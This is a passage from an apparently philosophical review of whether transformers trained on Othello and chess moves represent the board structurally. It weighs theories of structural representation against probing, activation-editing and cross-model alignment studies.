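Detectors and structural representations also differ in what controls them. A detector is set by the world outside the system, whereas a structural representation can change through processes inside it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare two people crossing a city. One knows the way and reacts to what she sees, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, so the streets control what she does. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. This person's steps depend largely on what happens inside the device, which works out the next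 turn from its stored map.

A detector still depends on its target when the causal chain between them is long or indirect. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to magnetic north, which leads the bacteria to the oxygen-free water that suits them. The particles have no causal contact with the oxygen level, but the bacteria still just react. A better sign of independence is offline use, where a system works with an inner structure while nothing outside is driving it, as when someone traces a route on a map for a trip next month. Offline use has three parts. The system transforms the structure by its own processes, it uses the result for some purpose such as choosing a route, and the result is useful to the extent that the transformation resembles what would really happen.

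Inner control is not enough for a structural similarity to be exploited, since a brain's activity might be controlled from within and still resemble nothing. Inner control also doesn't require a system to ignore the world. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a device with no senses that copes with its surroundings because its inner states happen to unfold in step with them. They add that no real system could last long like this, because it could never correct its mistakes. They expect real systems to combine inner control with detection. A satellite navigator, for example, has both a map and a receiver that detects its location.

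The contrast in control is less clear-cut than the contrast in relations. Almost any system with internal states has some control over what it does next, and a thermostat with a timer has a little more than one without. On this account, freedom from the target comes in degrees, as does the complexity of the structure and of the operations on it, and a very simple system can have a very simple structural representation.

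### Gładziejewski's four conditions

In earlier work, Gładziejewski set out four conditions for a structural representation, modelled on ordinary maps. It must resemble its target in structure, guide what the system does, be usable when decoupled from the target, and allow the system to detect its errors. A walker relies on the fit between the map and the hills, can plan the walk at home, and can notice that the map is wrong when a path isn't there.

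The action-guidance condition rules out a structure that resembles something but affects nothing, and the decoupling condition rules out a state that exists only while its target is causing it. For the condition on errors, Gładziejewski requires that the system itself be able to detect a mismatch, not just that its map can be wrong. A rat might detect one when it arrives at a remembered corner and finds no food. Defenders of the account usually add that the system then corrects its map, although correcting an error is a different ability from noticing one.

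Philosophers who use this list generally treat its four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation, but not as necessary, so a state that fails one might still represent in some other way. This matters for a network whose weights no longer change after training. Its inner board could sometimes be wrong without the network being able to detect the error, and it would be rash to conclude from this alone that the board represents nothing. The condition that a state can be wrong is more basic than the condition that the system can detect the error.

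### Shea's two requirements

Shea starts from Newman's problem and asks which of the countless structural matches a system could use. He requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to the relation between its internal states, and that the corresponding external things and the relation between them matter to what the system has to achieve.

He illustrates the inner requirement with the colour of neurons. Suppose the place cells in a rat's brain differed slightly in hue, and cells of similar hue happened to stand for nearby places. Similarity of hue is a real relation, and it would mirror nearness in the arena. But no process in the brain responds to a cell's colour, so the rat couldn't use the match to find its way. Co-activation is different, because when one cell activates another, this affects what happens next. "Systematically" means that the same relation has the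 same kind of effect wherever it occurs. If co-activation counts as one step of a route for one pair of cells, it should count as one step for every pair.

The outer requirement rules out matches with things that are irrelevant to the system. Some pattern in the rat's brain may well match the order of the planets, but that order has no bearing on what the rat needs to do. A thing is relevant if it bears directly on an outcome that the system produces reliably and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. For the rat, one such outcome is getting to food, which depends directly on distance. For Othello-GPT, it would be giving high scores to legal moves, which training rewarded. Whether a move is legal depends directly on the lines along which discs flank one another.

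A match that meets both requirements is available for use, but it counts as exploited only if it also helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. Shea's rough test for this resembles Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's. Among the candidate matches, he looks for the one whose accuracy most affects whether the system succeeds.

Shea also describes cases of sensitivity without exploitation. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where to find nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. But a bee that watches one dance flies off without comparing it with any other, so the relation among dances plays no part in what she does. In another case, a system looks up its reaction to each inner symbol in a table. Two symbols could be called related if the table prescribes similar reactions to them, but Shea doesn't count this, because the inner relation has to exist independently of how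 later processes respond to it. Otherwise, we could again choose relations freely.

Shea discusses the car whose rudder follows a groove. The car updates its place in the groove using its old place and the distance it has covered, so it relies on distances along the groove matching distances along the road. If beacons by the road constantly signalled the car's location and moved the rudder to the right point, the groove would look the same and steer the car in the same way. But according to Shea, the car would no longer exploit the structural match, because each point of the groove would only store a response to one location.

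Finally, a system can respond to a relation between two states without having a structural representation. In a structural representation, the relation between two states stands for a relation between the things those states stand for. When both eyes focus on a nearby object, they turn inwards, so a brain can estimate the object's distance by comparing a signal for the left eye's direction with one for the right's. This is not a structural representation, because the brain uses the relation between the signals to estimate the distance of an object that neither signal stands for.

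The two accounts overlap a good deal and can be combined. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain how to test whether a similarity matters, by varying its degree and measuring success, and Shea specifies which relations are eligible. On the combined account, a system exploits a structural similarity if its processing responds to the relations among its internal states and its success depends on how well these match the relations in the target. The accounts differ on decoupling. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use it as one of the marks that distinguish maps from detectors, but Shea's definition doesn't mention it, though the rat in his example does plan offline. A network that used its internal board only while reading a game could therefore meet Shea's definition and leave Gładziejewski and Miłkowski unsure whether the board was a map or a detector.

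Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task, and argues that on any interpretation it is unclear whether the concept can play the role recent theorists have given it. The disagreement between Shea and the other two over decoupling gives this worry some support, since both sides agree that the correspondence must be used but disagree about what counts as using it. The worry matters less for a question about one particular network, because we can ask about each kind of use separately.

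### Four questions for a decoded board

Accurate probes alone don't establish whether a relation among the decoded states mirrors a relation on the board. That requires a relation that can be measured in the activations without consulting a picture of the board, such as the angle between the probe directions for two squares. This relation should match one that matters in the game, such as whether the squares are adjacent or in the same line.

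The network may not use that relation, since an experimenter could measure an angle between directions that has no effect on any later layer. Finding a part of the network that becomes active when d5 is white and d4 is black would not be enough to show use, because that part might be a detector for that pair of squares alone. The network would have to treat the same relation in the same way across many pairs of squares, and its predictions would have to get worse as the relation fitted the board less well.

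On Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account, whether the decoded board is a structural representation depends partly on whether it can be decoupled from the moves played and whether it can be in error. A board completely determined by the list of moves at every step looks like the output of detectors. If the network ran its internal board ahead of the game to try out a move, that would be evidence for a structural representation. For error to be possible, there must be a difference between representing the position incorrectly and representing something else correctly.

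We need to know what a decoded board state's target is before we can measure how similar the two are and tell whether success depends on that similarity. The natural candidate is the position on the board, but the same states also vary with the list of moves and with the set of legal replies, and their structure might mirror either of these. Theorists disagree about whether use determines the target. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* notes that some think being exploitable fixes what a state represents, while others think it decides only whether the state represents anything at all. Williams also asks whether such a match can extend to the real world for a language model, which has only ever received text.

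## What has been decoded from transformers trained on Othello and chess moves?

Researchers have used probes to read the contents of nearly every square from networks trained on either game, and have changed which moves the networks predict by editing single squares. Most of these results date from 2022 to 2024. Studies from 2026 confirm the findings for Othello, but a large chess study disputes that networks use the decoded boards.

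### Learning to make legal moves

Li and colleagues collected about 140,000 games by expert Othello players and trained one copy of Othello-GPT on four-fifths of them. They trained another copy on 20 million games of random legal moves. Then they gave both networks new games and checked at every step whether the top-scoring move was legal. The top-scoring move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on expert games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

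A network could score this well by memorising games, so Li and colleagues picked one of Black's four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that weren't in its training data, so it can't have been recalling memorised games. Some of the positions might have appeared in training, though, because games with different openings can reach the same board.

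Karvonen suspected that the network trained on expert games did worse because it had too few of them. For chess, he trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human games from Lichess, a public website. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. They scored 46% and 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program that at that level plays roughly like a modest amateur. Karvonen checked 100 of the games, and by the tenth turn none still matched a game in the training data.

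### Reading the squares

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes on each layer, one per square, each to classify its square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate they found in any layer.

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, but only on the trained networks. This is some evidence that the nonlinear probes were not simply computing the board from the moves. An untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe could not compute the board from it. But an untrained network may encode the moves in a form that is harder for a probe to use.

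Because the linear probes failed, a sceptic could argue that a network with such entangled states has not really learned to represent the board, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains.

Nanda and colleagues found that the entanglement came from the labels used to train the probes. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In the opening shown earlier, the network encodes the black disc on d3 as "mine" when Black is to move and as "yours" when White is to move, even if the disc never flips. A linear probe for "black" would therefore have to weight the same direction positively after one move and negatively after the next, which it cannot do with fixed weights. A nonlinear probe can identify black discs by combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

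When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. It was 90.9% after the first layer and reached 99% after the fifth. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu got almost the same figures from a network they had trained themselves (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023), and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg again reached 99% (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026). The code that Li and colleagues reported as nonlinear in 2022 was therefore linear, but for a slightly different property from the one they had probed for.

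Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored 99.6% on the trained network and at most 37% on an untrained one. The untrained network is a weak baseline, because always guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game scores 62% without using the activations. The probes' improvement over that guess is still large.

The new coding suits Othello because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changed colour and the other player were to move, the legal moves would stay the same. The coding also affects what the states could be about. An edit that we describe as turning d5 black really assigns d5 to the player about to move. If the state for d5 is a detector, it detects a relation between a disc and a player.

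Nanda and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the word "linear". Suppose a network that computes gravitational force contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit encodes distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and nothing in the network makes either description the right one.

The network computes "empty" much more simply than "mine" and "yours". In the first layer, attention copies the names of the moves played so far to the current position. Nanda and colleagues compared the direction in which a played move pushes the activations with the probe direction for "empty" on the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones. After this attention step, a probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. The "empty" state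 comes close to being one of Ramsey's relays, since a move's name goes in and "not empty" comes out. The network needs several more layers to compute whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", because that depends on every later flip of the disc.

For chess, Karvonen used the same coding and trained one set of linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.1% of the time in the 8-layer network and 99.6% in the 16-layer one. Probes on untrained networks were right about 75% of the time, largely because many squares on a chessboard are empty.

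Accuracy on individual pieces is therefore more informative. Karvonen reports it as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the pieces of a given kind and rarely predicts one that isn't there. The score was at least 0.97 for every kind of piece in the trained networks and at most 0.69 in the untrained ones.

Linear probes do less well on some properties of the whole position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied them to 15 such properties in a chess network of Karvonen's 8-layer type. Some of these, such as whether there is a queen, require little knowledge of the board, while others, such as whether there is a fork (one piece attacking two others at once), require a great deal. The probes' F1 score was below 0.95 for six of the properties. The network may encode these six in a nonlinear form,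 or not at all.

### Editing a square in Othello

Each small step of Li and colleagues' gradient descent changes the activation vector as follows:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Researchers train a probe with the same kind of calculation, but in training they adjust the probe's weights and keep the activations fixed.

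In one of their examples, a single edit after the fifth layer flipped a disc, but the probe on the sixth layer again decoded the original colour. The change lasted when they repeated the edit in the following layers. They got the best results by editing from the fourth layer through the eighth. Earlier layers have not yet computed the board reliably, and starting later leaves too few layers to compute new moves from the altered board.

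Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it cannot, such as one with a disc that touches no other. The table gives the average number of errors per board (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) for these tests and for Nanda and colleagues' edits by addition.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
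| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The simpler method of adding a fixed direction works as well as gradient descent and is much less likely to succeed by accident. Gradient descent can find some change to 512 numbers that produces almost any output, whether or not the network normally works that way.

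No game in the training data leads to an unreachable board, so the network cannot have learned which moves go with that board as a whole and must build its predictions from smaller parts. Those parts might still be entire lines of squares, because a move's legality depends on individual lines, and each line on an unreachable board may also appear on reachable ones. The test therefore rules out a lookup table of whole boards, but the network could still be using a lookup table of lines.

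Li and colleagues also used edits to test which squares a predicted move depends on. They changed the state of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned some strategy.

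When a move would flip several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one affected the network's predictions, as the rules imply. For example, Black might play next to a line of two white discs with a black disc beyond them. If the nearer white disc turns black, Black's new disc flanks nothing along that line. If the farther one turns black, the new disc still flanks the nearer one, so the move stays legal. The network's predictions thus depend on where a square lies relative to the move. But 64 detectors with suitable connections to each possible move would produce the same pattern.

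Lee and colleagues later extended these edits by adding the directions for several squares together to change them all at once, and the errors stayed close to zero. This suggests that an experimenter can set the squares independently. The low error somewhat overstates how well the edits work, because they tried many edit strengths for each test case.

*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the experiment with networks trained on games under more than one set of rules. A probe trained on games with the standard rules was almost as effective for editing boards under a variant as the variant's own probe. So the network seems to encode the squares in much the same way when the rules for moving change. This gives some support to dividing the network into a part that computes the board and a part that computes the moves, as Ramsey's input-output notion would require.

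### Removing a piece in chess

Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe direction for "my pawn" on that square. He then drew five moves from the network's predictions and counted how many were legal on a board without that piece. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of these legal moves from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer network and from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer one.

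This is an easier test than the one in Othello. Without the edit, the network usually fails because it moves the missing piece. Nearly all its other moves are legal, so the detector for c2 could remove most of the failures just by switching off the moves that start from c2.

Karvonen's figures do show that removing a piece at least sometimes changed how the network moved other pieces. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone. For example, a queen on d3 might move to c2, which the pawn had occupied. In the 8-layer network, the share was at least 8.6%.

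The edits were also less precise than those in Othello. After Karvonen removed the pawn on c2, the other pawns also became less distinct in the probes' output. When he adjusted the strength of the edit for each move, he could get the network to make legal moves about 98% of the time, so some of the failures came from the editing method rather than the network.

### Where the network uses the board

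Probes decode the board more accurately towards the later layers, but edits to those layers aren't more effective at changing the network's predictions. Hazineh and colleagues showed this by comparing two possible next moves in the same game. They gave the network one move, then edited a single layer so that the probe decoded the board the other move would have produced. If the network used that layer's board, its predictions should have shifted towards those it makes after the other move. The predictions shifted this way mainly for edits in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were near their most accurate there.

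Karvonen found a similar pattern in his 8-layer chess network when he removed a piece at one layer only.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board | Difference from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The figure is 41.0% without any edit, so editing the last layer has almost no effect. Editing the first layer makes the predictions much worse, presumably because it disrupts the calculation before the network has computed the board state.

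Late edits fail because only the final scoring step remains after the last layer, and that step cannot work out which moves an altered board allows. By then the network has already used the board, and the probe is reading what earlier layers left behind. A probe can therefore decode the board just as accurately a few layers after it has stopped affecting the output.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks roughly as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But editing that board did not steer the one-layer networks' predictions. They are an example of what Millière and Buckner call ripples in the pond, where an observer can recover information that the system doesn't use. A four-layer network behaved much like the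 full one, so a network doesn't have to be large to use the board.

Even the full network doesn't always seem to need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the final scoring step to every layer to find the earliest one from which all the legal moves could be read. They compared it with the earliest layer from which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board, increasingly so as the game went on. This was still true when they checked only the squares that made the moves legal.

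Late in a game few squares are empty, and a larger share of those are legal moves, so simple rules of thumb may work well. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited boards after move 30, the errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network produces a rough prediction in its early layers and uses the board to refine it later. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had less effect late in the game, but they edited one layer at a time, and a network with several routes to the same answer can more easily compensate for a change to one layer.

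### States that are not squares

The same methods also reveal states that encode something other than a square's contents. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped the disc there. Probes for it reached an F1 score of 0.97. When they subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network tended to predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than editing the square directly.

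The "flipped" states are puzzling because they look like steps in replaying a game, where a program flips some discs on the previous board to get the next one. But a game can last 60 moves, and a network with eight layers cannot carry out 60 updates one after another. It must compute a disc's colour in some other way, and what the "flipped" states contribute is unclear. They do show that the network tracks d5 through at least one state besides the decoded board.

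Karvonen's chess networks also contain an estimate of how good the players are. Chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. Knowing a player's strength makes their moves easier to predict, so a network trained on human games can benefit from estimating it. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained one.

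He then took the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. In ordinary games against Stockfish, this raised the 16-layer network's score only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead cut the score to 11.9%.

The effect was much larger when each game began with 20 random moves, with the score rising from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these openings as played by weak players, which suggests the network had been predicting weak moves consistent with that skill level.

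The skill estimate passes the same two tests as the decoded squares. A linear probe can read it, and editing it changes the moves in the expected way. But it is a single quantity, and nothing suggests that it has parts whose relations mirror anything about the player, so it is a good example of a detector. If a detector can pass both tests, then a square that passes them may be a detector too.

### The challenge from newer chess studies

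*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) affects Karvonen's conclusions more than any other study. Two other recent chess papers do not bear on this question. The networks in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) receive the board as input, so decoding it from them would not be surprising, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark for networks that are taught the correct board directly.

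Researchers trained 24 chess networks on six collections of games, three of random play and three of good play. Some networks learned to predict the next token, and others learned to predict every legal continuation at once. Half of the networks were also trained to make the board readable from the last layer. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary games.

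Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black against an opponent that tried to provoke an illegal move. At each turn, the opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game.

A network trained on Lichess games to predict the next token failed less often, in just under 40% of games. But when the games began with 60 random moves, it failed in 86%. Not every failure was an illegal move, since networks sometimes wrongly predicted that the game was over. Even so, a high rate of legal moves in ordinary games doesn't show that a network has learned the rules of chess.

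In another version of the attack, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on that board, the attack should have led it to make illegal moves. The attack was often weak, and in some cases it caused fewer failures than letting the network choose both sides' moves. For the networks trained on the largest collections, at most 19% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the decoded board. The rest were illegal on that board too, so following a mistaken board doesn't explain most of these failures.

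The extra training supports the same conclusion, because with the larger collections it made the decoded board almost perfectly accurate but hardly reduced the number of failures. Balogh and Jelasity also compared two directions in activation space, one in which a small change most affects the probe's error and one in which it most affects the error in predicting moves. The two were nearly perpendicular in every network. They conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their models.

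That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer. Karvonen's edits to that layer had almost no effect, although the same network responded strongly to edits in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity would have obtained much the same results if their networks also used the board in the middle layers. The right angle between the two directions is also weak evidence, because most pairs of unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit any activations, and repeating Karvonen's edits layer by layer on the 24 networks could settle the matter.

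The study corrects the earlier picture in some respects. Late in a game, its probes became worse at finding pieces, but overall accuracy stayed high because they could predict that most squares were empty. An overall accuracy of 99% can therefore hide errors on the squares that matter most. The study also shows that the network can make an illegal move even when the decoded board is correct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network chooses moves only by applying the rules to that board, but it is compatible with a network that also uses cruder heuristics, which sometimes override the board.

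### What these results establish

The evidence for Othello is strong. Several groups have found a direction in the model's activations for each state of each square, and edits along these directions in the middle layers change the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. The evidence for chess is weaker because the edits come from a single study and only remove pieces, and nobody has yet reconciled them with the failures that Balogh and Jelasity provoked.

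*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws on probes and edits to describe the decoded state as a proxy for the board. The evidence shows that the network contains and uses information about the squares, but "proxy" suggests a stand-in for the whole position, which the edits don't establish. They all changed what the network encoded about particular squares. A test for a map would have to change how the states of different squares are related while leaving each square's own state intact, and none of the edits did this.

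## Do the decoded squares stand in relations that mirror the board?

An Othello network could mirror two structures. One is the spatial layout of the board, in which d5 lies directly below d4, and c4, d4 and e4 lie side by side. The other is the set of transitions between positions, in which each legal move turns one position into a particular next one. A network could mirror either structure without the other. It might hold 64 unrelated states, one for each square, and still update them all correctly after every move, or it might arrange its states like a grid and update them badly.

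The probe directions for neighbouring squares tend to resemble each other, but only modestly, and some of the resemblance comes from the games used to train the probes. The evidence on transitions is strong for the network's predictions but much weaker for its inner states. Nearly all of this research concerns Othello.

### Three codes for a three-by-three board

A network that tracks a single counter on a three-by-three board needs a different direction in activation space for each of the nine squares. In a separate code, all nine directions are perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of any two is 0.

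In a shared code, the network has one vector for each row, $r_1, r_2, r_3$, and one for each column, $c_1, c_2, c_3$. All six have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The direction for the square in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = r_i + c_j$$

Two squares in the same row have the same $r$ in their sums, so the dot product of their directions is 1. Each direction has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 1/2. The cosine is also 1/2 for two squares in the same column, and it is 0 for two squares that share neither a row nor a column.

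In a graded code, each square's vector is also the sum of a row vector and a column vector, but neighbouring rows have similar vectors. The middle row's vector has a cosine of 1/2 with the vectors for the top and bottom rows, which are perpendicular to each other. The column vectors follow the same pattern. The diagram shows the cosine between the top-left square's vector and the vector for each square on the board.

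```
   separate          shared             graded
  1   0   0        1   1/2  1/2       1   3/4  1/2
  0   0   0       1/2   0    0       3/4  1/2  1/4
  0   0   0       1/2   0    0       1/2  1/4   0
```

A linear probe can decode all three codes perfectly. It compares the activation vector with the nine directions, and the best match is always the direction for the square with the counter. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show which code the network uses.

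The codes differ in how much of the board they mirror. There are 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine directions among the squares. With the separate code, every shuffle leaves the table of cosines unchanged, so the code mirrors nothing spatial. Only 72 shuffles leave the table unchanged with the shared code, because the rows and the columns can each go in any of six orders, and rows can trade places with columns. A random assignment of directions to squares would therefore match the board one time in 5,040. Newman's objection does not apply, because anyone can measure the cosines before looking at a board.

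The shared code still doesn't determine which rows are adjacent, because exchanging the top and middle rows leaves all the cosines the same. Adjacency matters in Othello because a disc flanks opposing discs only along an unbroken line. The graded code does capture adjacency, since its cosines stay the same only under the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which also leave the flanking rule unchanged.

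The shared code can't distinguish some boards with more than one counter. Counters in the top-left and centre squares give $r_1 + c_1 + r_2 + c_2$, and so do counters in the top-middle and middle-left squares. A network that has to keep track of a whole board therefore can't use the shared code alone. It could add to each $d_{ij}$ another perpendicular vector, $e_{ij}$, unique to that square. The cosine for squares in the same row or column then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the pattern stays the same.

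With this repair, a probe could read each square from $e_{ij}$ alone. Its nine directions would then be perpendicular, although the directions in which the network writes the squares are not. Conversely, if neighbouring squares often hold discs of the same colour, a probe may use one square as evidence about the next, and its directions will overlap even if the network's do not. The angles between probe directions are therefore only a rough guide to how the network encodes the squares.

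### Grids in pictures of the probes

In their original study, Li and colleagues looked for spatial structure by treating each square's probe as a vector. They plotted the 64 vectors using principal component analysis, which keeps the few dimensions along which a set of points varies most, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the plot looked somewhat like the grid of a board.

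However, a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for the untrained network. That version must come from the games and the way the probe learns from them. Discs spread outwards from the centre, so a move on one square carries some information about the squares around it. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

Their linear probes had also read the squares poorly, because they labelled pieces as black or white. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis in two dimensions with the "mine" and "yours" probes of Nanda and colleagues and finds a clearer grid, with rows and columns that form roughly straight lines. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the network's structure mirrors the board, since the network could have scattered the squares' directions at random and tracked spatial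 relations by other means. But better probes would also pick up the correlations between squares more cleanly, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the dimensions in which the directions might differ.

Measuring the angles avoids that loss. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games and computed the cosine between the directions for every pair of squares. Adjacent squares had more similar directions than distant ones. For example, the direction for d3 resembled those for the squares around it and along its diagonals. This pattern is closer to the graded code than to the separate one.

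One of Baldwin's edits shows that the overlap can affect the network's predictions. Flipping the disc on a1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves in that position. But the probe direction for a1 overlapped with b2's, so the edit flipped b2 as well, and the network gave a low probability to the legal move b4.

Baldwin leaves open which of two explanations accounts for this mistake. The network itself might store a1 and b2 in overlapping directions. Or the probe might have learned to use b2 as a weak sign of what is on a1, in which case its direction for a1 would contain a little of the network's direction for b2, and adding it would affect both squares.

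Baldwin also replaced the whole activation vector at one layer with a vector calculated from a different game's board. The calculation inverts the probes for all 64 squares together, so it takes their overlaps into account. Across about 28,000 replacements, the network's predictions fitted the new board best when the replacement came after the fourth or fifth layer. The later layers can therefore distinguish legal from illegal moves fairly well using a vector built only from the desired readings of the 64 squares. This supports the view that the network uses the decoded board, but it doesn't show whether the similarity between the directions for neighbouring squares contributes.

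### Agreement between networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probing each square separately cannot reveal how a network arranges the board as a whole. They instead compare networks with one another. They trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello games, then tested whether a linear map could transform one model's activations into another's.

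The models process the same games, and each partial game gives one activation vector from the final layer of each model. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two models' collections of vectors, the method looks for the matrix

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

that brings the first collection as close as possible to the second. In the supervised version, the algorithm learns from 1,000 games for which it has the right pairs of vectors. In the unsupervised version, it has no pairs to start from. A second network tries to tell mapped vectors from genuine ones, and the algorithm adjusts $W$ until it can't, then refines the result. Researchers first developed this technique to match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary.

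After the mapping, the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, depending on the pair of models, the games and the version of the method. For example, GPT-2 and Bart reached 93.1% with supervision on random games. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models induce the layout of the Othello board, though their diagram of the experiment adds the qualification "up to isomorphism". Their abstract also claims up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, but the alignment scores are cosines rather than accuracies, and all are below 99%.

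Alignment between two networks is evidence that they mirror the board only if at least one of them is known to match it. Suppose two networks both use the separate code for the three-by-three board, each with its own set of nine perpendicular directions. A rotation maps one set exactly onto the other, so the networks align perfectly even though neither mirrors any spatial relations.

The alignment also pairs moments in games rather than squares. Two models might arrange these moments similarly because both encode the number of moves played or predict similar next moves. Aligning a trained model with an untrained one would help show how much of the agreement comes from shared inputs.

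The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with so little training ranked an illegal move first 27% to 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% after training on the full data set. Agreement between models that break the rules so often can't be good evidence that they share an accurate board. The unsupervised scores are also sometimes much higher than the supervised ones (97.2% against 79.1% for Bart and Mistral on random games), which is odd because the supervised method starts with more information. The score may partly measure how well the two clouds of points overlap, whether or not corresponding points coincide.

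Yuan and Søgaard's pictures of individual positions bear more directly on the layout. They took a model's top predicted next move and looked for the squares whose vectors were closest to that move's vector. In the position they discuss, the closest square was next to the predicted move for both of the best models. A square touches about a tenth of the other squares on average, so this would happen fairly rarely by chance, but two cases are not enough to establish a pattern.

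### Squares as combinations of parts

Lee and colleagues provide the best measurements of spatial structure because they compare a real network with artificial ones that have no such structure. Their method uses tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to explain how a network could store structured information. In this scheme, a network has one vector for each role and one for each thing that can fill a role. It stores a pairing by multiplying the two vectors and stores a whole structure by adding up the products. On an Othello board, the squares are roles, and "empty", "mine" and "yours" are the things that fill them.

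If $r_s$ is the vector for square $s$ and $f_{y(s)}$ the vector for its current state, the whole board is a matrix

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

and the score for state $c$ on square $s$ is $r_s^{\top} B f_c$. The probe computes $B$ from the activation vector and learns the square vectors and state vectors along the way. An ordinary set of linear probes learns 192 unrelated directions, three for each square. This one has to build all of them from 64 square vectors and three state vectors.

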